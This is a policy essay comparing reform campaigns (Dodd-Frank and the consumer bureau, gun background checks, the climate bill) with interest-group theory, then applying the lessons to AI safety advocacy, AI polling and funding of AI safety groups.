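The 2008 financial crisis gave reformers a much bigger opportunity than tobacco campaigners had. Mortgage losses brought down or crippled several large financial firms, and Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the rest. In July 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put new limits on banks and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police mortgages, credit cards and other household financial products. Much of the law is still in force. The bureau still exists, but by late 2026 it had almost stopped bringing new cases.

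### Two unequal lobbies

In May 2010, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, used lobbying reports to count more than 3,000 lobbyists working on the bill for some 850 clients, mostly businesses. That was more than five lobbyists for each member of Congress. According to the reports, the clients had spent about $1.3 billion on lobbying of all kinds since the start of 2009.

The main coalition on the other side was Americans for Financial Reform (AFR), which more than 200 consumer, labour, civil rights and community groups formed in 2009. It had a small central staff and a budget in the low millions of dollars, a rough estimate that excludes the lobbyists and researchers its member groups employed. The industry's total was several hundred times AFR's, but that ratio exaggerates the gap for the same reasons as the highest ratios for AI.

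The coalition did not win everything it might have wanted. In May 2010, the Senate voted 61 to 33 against a proposal to force some of the largest banks to shrink. Twenty-seven Democrats voted against it.

### How the consumer bureau came about

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a consumer agency for finance in 2007, before the crisis, in an article titled *Unsafe at Any Rate* after Ralph Nader's book on cars. She pointed out that lenders could sell a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of putting a family out of its home, though nobody could sell a toaster with the same chance of burning the house down. Several agencies were already partly responsible for protecting borrowers, but none had that as its main job.

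The crisis made her idea politically possible. The Obama administration included the agency in its reform plan of June 2009, and AFR made it a priority. *Politics of Regulatory Reform*, a conference paper on how the law passed, describes the agency as one of the most controversial proposals until fairly late in the process. Supporters gave up a requirement that lenders offer simple standard products. The Senate placed the agency inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but gave it its own director and rules.

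Car dealers got the best-known exemption. They arrange loans for many of their customers, and the Pentagon wanted the bureau to cover them because some dealers had cheated soldiers. In May 2010, the Senate voted 60 to 30 to tell its negotiators to exempt the dealers, against Obama's wishes. The final law exempted most dealers that pass their loans on to a bank or finance company.

Olson's theory doesn't explain this very well, because there were roughly 18,000 new-car dealers, too many for any one of them to pay for a campaign. But they already had a trade association, and they averaged about 40 per House district. A member of Congress could refuse a Wall Street bank more easily than several dozen local employers, many of whom sponsored local baseball teams. The bureau could still regulate the lenders that bought the dealers' loans. It issued guidance to use that power against discriminatory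 pricing, but Congress cancelled the guidance in 2018.

### Why a weak coalition had influence

Kastner (2016) argues in *The Power of Weak Interests in Financial Reforms* that to beat opponents with far more resources, as the bureau's supporters did, weak groups have to form a broad coalition among themselves and then ally with influential people in and outside Congress who already share their goals. The crisis made such allies easier to find because politicians were reluctant to be seen helping banks. Kastner's argument is close to Trumbull's idea of a legitimacy coalition, and it fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbying works mainly by helping allies. It also suggests that AFR would have achieved much less under a president who opposed the bureau.

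Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that once the law had passed, small advocacy groups did significantly better against the financial industry than existing theories predict. The groups kept reform in the news and developed their own expertise, so regulators could consult someone other than the banks.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter was more sceptical. *Institutional Strangulation* (2010), which he mostly wrote before the law passed, argues that reforms serving a broad public usually die without being openly defeated. The constitution gives opponents several chances to block a bill, and committees, party tactics and professional prejudices add more. Carpenter particularly stressed that existing agencies defend their jurisdiction and reputation. A new consumer agency would take powers from bank regulators, so they had their own reasons to resist it.

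Carpenter was too pessimistic about whether Congress would create the bureau. His argument fits the following years better, because most of the damage came from delay, vacancies and lawsuits rather than repeal.

### Writing the rules

Dodd-Frank left much of the detail to regulators. By one count, it required 398 rules, and agencies had written only 38 percent of them by June 2013 (Common Dreams, 2013).

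The law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied one of the most disputed provisions, the Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. The Obama administration resisted the rule until January 2010. Obama endorsed it two days after the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts amid public anger over bailouts and bonuses. Supporters then needed Brown's vote to pass the whole bill, and he reportedly used it to win exceptions that helped Massachusetts financial firms.

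*Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec 2013) examines the period before regulators publish a proposed rule. Courts tend to reject final rules that differ much from the proposal, so agencies do most of their work during this period. Outsiders can rarely observe that work, but after Dodd-Frank five agencies began to publish logs of their meetings. The table shows Krawiec's count of contacts about the Volcker rule from July 2010 to October 2011.

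| Participant | Contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms | 351 | 78.2% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| The rule's two Senate sponsors, Paul Volcker and their staffs | 12 | 2.7% |

The industry side had 93.1 percent of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, nearly as many as all the rule's supporters combined. But these figures count each participant in a meeting separately. Four unions that attended one meeting at the Securities and Exchange Commission count as four contacts, and one trade association meeting included 27 financial firms.

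The gap is smaller, but still about six to one, when counted by separate meetings. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* reports that regulators had held at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with reform groups by the time they finished the rule.

Members of the public sent nearly all of the written comments. Regulators received about 8,000 letters, of which 7,316 were copies or slight variations of one form letter that AFR, Public Citizen and the consumer group US PIRG had given their supporters. Another 515 individuals wrote their own letters. Fewer than 100 letters came from everyone else, including banks, trade associations, academics and members of Congress.

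The individuals were angry, but few suggested how to write the rule. Their letters averaged 86 words, and one consisted only of the word "regulate". A letter from the securities industry's trade association was 19,500 words long, almost half the length of the 515 individual letters combined.

### Why detailed work counts for so much

The Volcker rule allows a bank to buy bonds in order to sell them to customers, but not to bet on their price. The two kinds of trade are much alike, and the main difference is what the trader intends, so regulators had to find a test they could apply to trading records. *The Volcker Rule* (Krawiec and Liu, 2015) describes disputes over how broad the exemption for serving customers should be, whether limits would make bonds harder to trade, and how much that would cost. Letters calling for bankers to be jailed don't help regulators answer these questions.

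Regulators also have to think about lawsuits. An agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court, as the auto safety regulator often did. In 2011, an appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors, because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. When a bank's lawyers send a detailed letter, they are advising the agency and also warning it of what they would argue in court.

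This work costs a lot, and much of it never appears in lobbying reports, which leave out public comments and most contact with the civil servants who draft rules. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013) quotes a Washington Monthly writer who wrote that the industry had been "spending billions of dollars on lawyers and lobbyists" to weaken the law, but nobody can check that figure against public records.

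Lobbying regulators seems to benefit firms financially. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, notes that regulated firms use both meetings and comments more than other groups do, and looks for the benefit in their share prices just after rules are announced. Other estimates of this kind suggest that when the Federal Reserve announced a rule, the shares of banks that had commented did slightly better than those of banks that had not. The commenters' shares ranked around the 55th to 62nd percentile, where the 50th would mean no advantage. The difference was worth about $7 billion in total, though some of it may reflect which banks choose to comment rather than what their comments achieved.

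Hedge funds wanted banks to keep investing in them, so they did not support a strict rule. Krawiec had expected some firms to support one, since hedge funds compete with banks' own traders. Large pension investors mostly did not take part. The industry was therefore more united in its dealings with the agencies than it had looked in the press.

Even so, the reformers had some success. The Nation judged that they had made a real difference to the final rule of December 2013, despite being vastly outnumbered. JPMorgan's loss in 2012 of about $6 billion on trades that it described as hedging had helped the reformers argue for a narrower exemption. According to *The Swamp Fighters* (Light and Jacob, 2017), Better Markets, a reform group that a hedge fund manager helped to finance, took part in more than 225 rulemakings during the Obama years with a team of 20. Ziegler and Woolley found that a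 small expert staff can matter a good deal, but this one had to cover an average of more than 11 rulemakings per person.

Lobbying doesn't fully explain the rules, either. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) argues that regulators differed in how strictly they treated banks and asset managers partly because of their own ideas about what regulation is for, and partly because they were concerned for their reputations.

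### Loosening the law

The first notable repeal came in December 2014. Dodd-Frank had required banks to move some of their riskier derivatives trading out of the units that hold insured deposits. Congress removed most of that requirement in a spending bill needed to keep the government open, using language that Citigroup's lobbyists had largely drafted. R. Douglas Arnold thought voters could hardly trace votes of this kind to their own representative.

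In 2017, Republicans cancelled a CFPB rule that would have let customers sue banks as a group, with the vice president breaking a tie in the Senate. Such lawsuits address the collective action problem because one lawyer can sue on behalf of a million people who were wrongly charged a $30 fee, when hardly any of them would sue on their own.

The largest rollback of Dodd-Frank, a law passed in May 2018, raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. It also exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule. Seventeen members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for it. Small and regional banks were its most effective advocates because they had not caused the crisis and had branches in nearly every state. Regulators loosened the Volcker rule for larger banks in 2019 and 2020.

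Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. A Federal Reserve review concluded that the 2018 law and the looser rules that followed had made supervision less effective. The old rules might not have saved the bank, though, because its managers ignored the ordinary risk of rising interest rates and its supervisors were slow to act on problems they had found.

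### Attacks on the bureau's independence

The designers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expected its opponents to try again to weaken it. They funded it through the Federal Reserve, so that Congress could not withhold its money through the annual budget, and gave it a director whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Industry groups wanted to replace the director with a commission and put the budget under Congress. *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest* (Wilmarth, 2012) defended the bureau against this campaign soon after the bureau opened. Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director until 2013.

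Both protections later weakened. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. In 2022, an appeals court held the bureau's funding unconstitutional in a case brought by payday lenders' trade groups, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the bureau's funding cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

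By early 2025, the bureau estimated that it had won about $21 billion for consumers in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. That is roughly $80 for each American adult, or $6 a year since the bureau opened, which most people would not notice losing.

### The bureau in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, President Trump put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of the bureau as acting director. Vought later told a House committee that it should not "exist in its current form", as Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'* (2026) reports. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) describes what changed:

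- The bureau closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies.
- It dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases and started one new one. It had previously started between 8 and 56 a year.
- Its staff fell by 679 people, almost 40 percent, between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures.

The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal authority. Supporters of the changes had also accused the bureau of breaking its own rules under its previous director. A November 2026 inspector general's report found that the bureau had followed the applicable procedures, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November's Landslide Victory* (2026), a partisan source.

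Courts prevented deeper cuts. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the bureau's staff, but a judge blocked the plan in March 2025. A year later, it proposed cutting about two-thirds, and in June 2026 an appeals court stopped it from doing so immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In July, the bureau and its staff union agreed to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

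Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. By then the bureau was largely inoperable, and much of its recent work had been undoing its earlier work, according to Sweet's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026). A Senate committee approved Johnson in September on a party-line vote. In December, before the full Senate had voted, the US Chamber of Commerce told senators that it strongly supported him (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026). His confirmation would end the freeze on layoffs.

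It isn't clear how much of this was due to the industry's money. Financial firms had campaigned against the bureau for 15 years, but a president who wanted to shrink the government might have targeted it anyway. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the administration's position mattered far more than either side's resources, and the bureau's history fits that finding. A poorly funded coalition won the bureau's creation with help from a supportive administration, and a later administration that opposed the bureau stopped most of its work without repealing the law.

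### Which conditions were present?

| Condition | Creating the bureau, 2007–10 | Writing the Volcker rule, 2010–13 | Keeping the bureau working, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | Warren | Volcker and two senators | Warren, now a senator in the minority |
| Patron | Unions and foundations | Much the same, and a hedge fund manager | The staff union, in court |
| Focusing event | The financial crisis | JPMorgan's trading loss | None of comparable size |
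| Sustained salience | Yes, until the law passed | Limited | Low |
| Alternative venue | Little needed; the White House was an ally | Little beyond the agencies | Federal courts and the states |
| Divided industry | In part; dealers and small banks sought their own terms | No | No clear split |

The reformers needed a majority in Congress once to pass the law, and they had it while the crisis was fresh and their allies held the White House. To keep the law effective, they then had to defend it in every rulemaking, court case and budget, and after every presidential election. AFR and Better Markets could keep up with some of this, but they could not make up for losing the White House. A safety group that planned only to get an AI bill passed would be unprepared for most of the work.

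The bureau's supporters now have to rely mainly on the states. Dodd-Frank lets state attorneys general enforce many of its consumer protections, whatever the bureau does. But GAO found that the bureau had also stopped taking part in joint examinations and enforcement with the states, so each state has to find the staff and money for its own cases.

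## When has a popular cause lost to organised opponents?

Auto safety, tobacco and finance are poor evidence of how often a diffuse interest wins, because all three are famous for ending in reform. We can't judge Nader's methods only from a history of laws that passed, where they look effective. We would also need to know how many campaigners used much the same methods and failed.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept unions weak, and many concluded that weak unions help an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation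 in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for only 7 percent, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. The earlier studies had left out the many slow-growing countries that also repressed their unions.

A partial remedy is to look at popular causes that lost. Two of the best-documented examples failed in the US Senate within three years of each other.

### Background checks for gun buyers

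On December 14, 2012, a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Federal law then required a background check only when a licensed dealer sold a gun. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending the checks to other sales at gun shows and on the internet. In polls, about 90 percent of Americans supported wider checks.

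On April 17, 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the background check amendment, but it failed because it needed 60 votes. Senate rules let members hold up a bill indefinitely, a tactic called a filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, and the Senate's leaders had agreed in advance to require 60 votes for this amendment, according to the Washington Informer (2013). The majority leader, Harry Reid, supported it but switched to "no" at the last minute so that he could bring it up again, so its true support was 55, as Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains. Four Republicans voted for it, and four Democrats besides Reid voted against it. Even if a simple majority had been enough in the Senate, the Republican-controlled House would still have had to agree before the amendment could become law.

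Opponents of gun control cared more about the issue than its supporters did. In a January survey, Pew Research Center (2013) found that 23 percent of people who prioritised gun rights had given money to a group that takes a position on guns, compared with 5 percent of those who prioritised gun control. The gun rights group was also about twice as likely to have contacted a public official. In another Pew Research Center survey, 41 percent of gun rights supporters said they would not vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on guns, even if they agreed with the candidate on most other issues, compared with 31 percent of gun control supporters.

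*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether senators respond to such voters. A third of the Senate faces election every two years, so on any vote some senators are close to an election and others are years away. Democratic senators were more likely to vote for gun rights as their own elections approached. The effect disappeared among those who were retiring or held safe seats, as one would expect if fear of losing caused it. Lancaster University's *Why does Congress oppose gun laws backed by more than 90% of US citizens?*, an account of the group's earlier work, adds that the effect remained after controlling for gun lobby contributions. Senators who received more of that money were also more likely to vote the lobby's way, so money may have played some part.

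The winning side included the National Rifle Association (NRA), which had about 4 million members, so it was not a small group in Olson's sense. Spending on gun lobbying was only about 2 percent of what the finance and insurance industries spent on lobbying. The NRA's influence came mainly from members who would vote on this one issue. Such a minority can also support regulation. Bouton and colleagues found that Republican senators became more likely to vote for environmental rules as elections approached, and attribute this to committed green voters.

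The 90 percent figure also made the cause look stronger than it was. In Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Senate Gun Vote* (2013), only 47 percent of Americans were angry or disappointed about the Senate vote, while 39 percent were relieved or very happy. Pew asked about "new gun control legislation" that included background checks, and many people seem to have answered based on their general view of gun control, which divided the country almost evenly. In the 16 states where both senators had voted no, 46 percent were pleased and 37 percent unhappy. Many of the senators who went against the national polls were probably not far from their own voters' views.

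### The climate bill

In June 2009, the US House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to limit carbon emissions through cap and trade. Under this system, the government sets a limit on total emissions and lowers it over time, and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The Senate never passed a version. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, gave up on passing one in July 2010, when it was clear that no version would come close to the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

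In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) estimated what each sector spent lobbying on climate change. He searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", then multiplied each sector's lobbying spending by the share of its reports that contained them. This avoids counting a company's whole lobbying budget as climate spending. Most totals for AI lobbying do count whole budgets, which is their main flaw.

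| Sector | Climate lobbying, 2000–2016 ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | 554 | 26% |
| Fossil fuels | 370 | 18% |
| Transportation | 252 | 12% |
| Environmental organisations | about 60 | 3% |

Much of the rest came from 231 smaller types of industry, each accounting for no more than 2 percent. Businesses that produced or used a lot of fossil fuel, together with general business associations, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

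These are sector totals, and the sectors were divided over the bill. Utilities that burned a lot of natural gas expected to gain from it and lobbied for it, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to both a coalition that supported climate legislation and one that opposed it. The 10-to-1 ratio had also been roughly constant since 2005, so it cannot explain why the bill passed one chamber but not the other.

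Spending rose and fell with the bill's chances, from $92.5 million in the 2005–06 Congress to $715.5 million in 2009–10, then down to $153.8 million by 2015–16. AI companies could likewise spend several times what they do now if Congress came close to passing a strict law.

### Did the reformers choose the wrong strategy?

In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blames much of the failure of cap-and-trade legislation in Congress on environmental groups' reliance on the US Climate Action Partnership. This coalition of large companies and environmental groups negotiated a detailed plan before Congress took up the issue. The companies had the stronger bargaining position because they could push for favourable terms inside the coalition while their trade associations fought the bill outside it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making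 concessions.

The reformers relied on advertising to win over the public rather than organising supporters. One campaign spent about $50 million on advertisements that promised more jobs and less pollution but didn't explain what the bill would do for individual people. Opponents told families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year. That summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted members of Congress at public meetings, and the reformers had no comparable group of supporters to send.

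Skocpol contrasts this with Health Care for America Now, a coalition that organised local groups in the districts of nearly all Democrats in Congress. It raised $47 million, considerably less than climate donors had spent. President Obama signed a health care law in March 2010.

Eric Pooley, who wrote a book on the climate campaign and then joined one of the environmental groups in the partnership, defended the partnership in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that it was the main reason the bill passed the House, and that reformers had tried to build outside support but ran out of time. He also blamed Obama for putting health care first. The blogger Joe Romm argued in Grist that the worst mistake was not using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only 51 votes. Reid had considered it, but the heads of Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund talked him out of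 it. Duke's chief executive believed the 60-vote requirement would ensure that the bill met his terms.

In Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol replied to Romm that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing climate legislation with 51 votes. The reply is strong, because Reid could hardly have found 51 votes for a procedure that so many of his own members opposed.

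Skocpol's own remedy of local organising has a similar weakness. The journalist David Roberts agreed with her in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* that reformers had mistaken broad support for strong support. But he pointed out in a sequel that the health coalition had not won over a single Republican senator. It only had to keep nervous Democrats on side while the party briefly had 60 senators. To pass a carbon cap, local organising would have had to win over Republicans or coal-state Democrats. Skocpol seems right about why support for the bill was weak, but it's doubtful that a better-organised base could have passed it in 2010.

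### The five cases compared

| | Auto safety | Tobacco | Finance | Gun checks | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result in Congress | Won, 1966 | Won, 2009 | Won, 2010 | Lost, 2013 | Lost, 2010 |
| Entrepreneur | Nader, Ribicoff | Local activists, health groups | Warren | Manchin, Toomey, victims' families | Al Gore, heads of environmental groups |
| Patron | No large donor | Few at first; later, cigarette taxes | Unions, foundations | Michael Bloomberg | Large foundations |
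| Focusing event | GM's investigation of Nader | The 1964 report, the leaked papers | The 2008 crisis | Sandy Hook | None |
| Sustained salience | Until the law passed | In some places and years | Until the law passed | Until the vote | No |
| Alternative venue | Senate subcommittee, White House | Councils, ballots, courts | Little needed | States | States, federal regulators |
| Divided industry | No | Only after 2000 | In part | No | Yes |
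| Did the result last? | Yes, though rule-writing slowed | Mostly | The law did; its consumer bureau nearly stopped | Mostly; a narrower law passed in 2022 | No cap since; Congress passed subsidies in 2022 and cut many in 2025 |

None of the six conditions separates the wins from the losses. All five causes had entrepreneurs, and both losing causes had richer patrons than Nader did. The gun campaign had a horrifying focusing event, and 39 percent of Americans were still following the debate very closely in the week of the vote. Industry was more divided over climate than over auto safety. Both losing causes also won something in other venues. Washington state's voters approved wider background checks in 2014, for example, and California set up a cap-and-trade system. The president's support doesn't separate the cases either, because all five causes had it.

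The clearest difference between the popular causes that won and those that lost is whether their opponents had voters of their own. Car makers, cigarette companies and banks had plenty of money, but few people would choose a senator on their behalf. Philip Morris tried to build a following through the National Smokers Alliance, but it got hardly any dues-paying members. The gun bill's opponents had the NRA's members, and the climate bill's opponents had the Tea Party. The opponents of these two bills also needed only 41 senators to block them.

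Successful campaigns also suffered some defeats. Car dealers, with businesses in every district, won an exemption from the consumer bureau, and angry drivers got Congress to ban the seat-belt interlock. A rule seems more vulnerable when ordinary people notice the burdens it puts on them, such as a buzzer in the car, paperwork for a gun sale or a higher electricity bill.

The health care bill is at least one exception to this explanation, because it passed even though the Tea Party fought it as hard as the climate bill. A bill can evidently pass despite opposition from voters if it has enough votes in Congress.

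### What five cases can support

The gun vote shows that an entrepreneur, a patron, a terrible event and months of public attention are not always enough to win, even together. The 1966 law passed without a rich patron or a divided industry, so neither is always necessary. One case is enough to disprove a claim that something is always necessary or always sufficient.

Five cases are too few to show how likely a campaign is to win, or how much each condition adds to its chances. There are more conditions than cases, so many explanations fit equally well. The explanation based on opposing voters came from these same five cases, so it should be tested on other cases before anyone relies on it much.

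Adding two defeats doesn't make the sample representative either. Both bills got much further than most, and causes that never get a hearing leave little to study. Even among the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, most ended with no policy change. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, adds that researchers often disagree about which cases are worth comparing. A gun law that applies to millions of private sellers may be a poor guide to a rule for a handful of AI developers.

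### How AI differs from the older industries

AI changes much faster than cars or cigarettes did. If a regulator takes three years to write a standard, companies may have already stopped selling the systems it was meant to cover. Fast change also makes slow, partial progress less valuable. The climate activist Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that partial gains helped in health care but do much less against global warming, which has a time limit. Tobacco campaigners had decades to win one town at a time, though many smokers died in the meantime. But rapid change also gives campaigners more chances, because a new kind of system can cause a new scandal before the public has forgotten the last one.

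Competition with China lets AI companies argue, as cigarette makers never could, that strict rules at home would give a rival a military advantage. A version of this argument worked in 1997, when the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that put new limits on rich countries but not on developing ones such as China. But national security can also be a reason for more control, because a government that regards AI as a strategic technology may want to test the models, guard them against theft and restrict who can buy them.

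General Motors was also a giant in 1966, so the size of the biggest AI developers is less of a change than it seems. Car making supported far more jobs than AI development does, and AI developers lack the car dealers' presence in every district. A safety rule for a few large developers would also place few visible burdens on anyone else, and in that respect it resembles the auto safety law more than a carbon cap. This could change if people came to rely on AI products and a rule made those products noticeably worse, as the interlock did with cars.

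Cigarette makers denied the danger of smoking for decades, until leaked papers exposed them. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Safety campaigners can therefore use the industry's own words against it without waiting for a leak, but some listeners will take such warnings as advertising for a powerful product. Companies that support regulation also want a say in its terms. Duke Energy's role in the climate bill shows how an ally can use its position to keep a law within limits it likes.

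The greatest harms that AI safety groups warn about have not happened. Nader could point to tens of thousands of road deaths a year, while warnings about losing control of AI rest on experiments, forecasts and smaller failures. Climate campaigners had a similar difficulty, and theirs is the only case in the table without a focusing event. Acting early has one political advantage. By the time Congress dealt with cigarettes, millions of Americans smoked and whole regions depended on tobacco for income. A rule against a dangerous kind of AI system could take effect before many customers or workers depend on it.

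## Does AI safety advocacy speak for the public?

Most Americans want slower AI development and stricter rules, even though the greatest harms that safety groups warn about have not happened. The public therefore agrees with safety advocates on the general direction of policy. But most people care more about other issues, and much of the money for AI safety advocacy comes from a few rich donors and one AI company.

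In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

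These results don't depend on one pollster's method. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that chose people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. Each found more negative than positive views of AI. The table combines two of those surveys with the September polls.

| Pollster | 2026 dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
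|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27; 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% little or none |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
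| Pew | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Ipsos | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | AI's effect on society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good, the rest in between |

Wording still affects the answers a good deal. Only 9 percent chose the positive answer when Pew offered a middle option, compared with 34 percent when Quinnipiac asked people to choose between harm and good. The survival question makes it easy to express concern, because "could potentially" covers even a remote chance. Roser takes the answers to mean that 73 percent believe AI might threaten humanity's survival, but some of them may be only mildly worried about something they consider very unlikely.

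Quinnipiac also ran its poll soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. The warnings may have raised concern about survival, but the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives had hardly changed from 55 percent in March.

Few people want to stop AI for good. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

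The 86 percent are not necessarily committed supporters. Wider background checks for gun buyers were about as popular in 2013, yet fewer than half of Americans were unhappy when the Senate rejected them. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower development, but people might feel differently about a rule that made a product they use every day more expensive.

### How much do people care, and about which harms?

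An October AP-NORC poll asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85 percent named the economy, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. Because people could name several issues, far fewer than 35 percent would have put AI first.

Expectations in Congress had been lower still. In Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 percent expected inflation to be. The two surveys asked different questions six months apart, so they don't show that the staff were wrong. But a legislator who thinks voters will ignore AI has little reason to fear voting against a safety bill.

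People also have different worries about AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that much importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The same article quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who fear that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year.

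"Human control" could mean preventing an AI takeover, or just having a person make the final decision on a loan. In Quinnipiac's poll, which separated the dangers more clearly, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Groups that focus on loss of control therefore share a concern with much of the public, but it isn't most people's main concern.

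Data centers provoke the clearest opposition. Seventy-two percent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed building one in their community and 21 percent supported it. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent were opposed, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. These harms are concentrated in particular places, which makes it easier to organise against them. However, someone who objects to a data center because of noise or electricity prices, or a parent who wants limits on chatbots for children, may have no opinion on whether AI companies should test their models. Safety groups can ally with such people, but they can't count all of them as supporters of rules on catastrophic risk.

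### Who pays?

Public First Action is the best-funded group on this side whose income is at least partly known. By June 30, 2026, it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic reportedly gave another $20 million in July, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, also puts the company's total at $40 million. If so, Public First Action has raised at least $100 million, at most 40 percent of it from Anthropic. The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest.

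The requirement that Anthropic's first gift pay only for public education matters less than it seems to. Public First Action had more than $60 million from other donors, so the requirement would change its plans only if the group had otherwise meant to spend less than $20 million on education. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers have also given their own money to the super PACs linked to Public First Action.

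Foundations have supported AI safety groups for much longer. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, says Coefficient Giving has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so a group that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on someone whose wealth has grown with one of them. The youth-led group Encode AI has relied mainly on the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

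Some of the money comes from AI company employees who don't share their employers' politics. They are among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, as are unions of teachers and university professors. The group had raised $11.7 million by October. Other donors gave in response to industry spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he did not want AI companies to silence candidates as he thought the crypto industry had in 2024.

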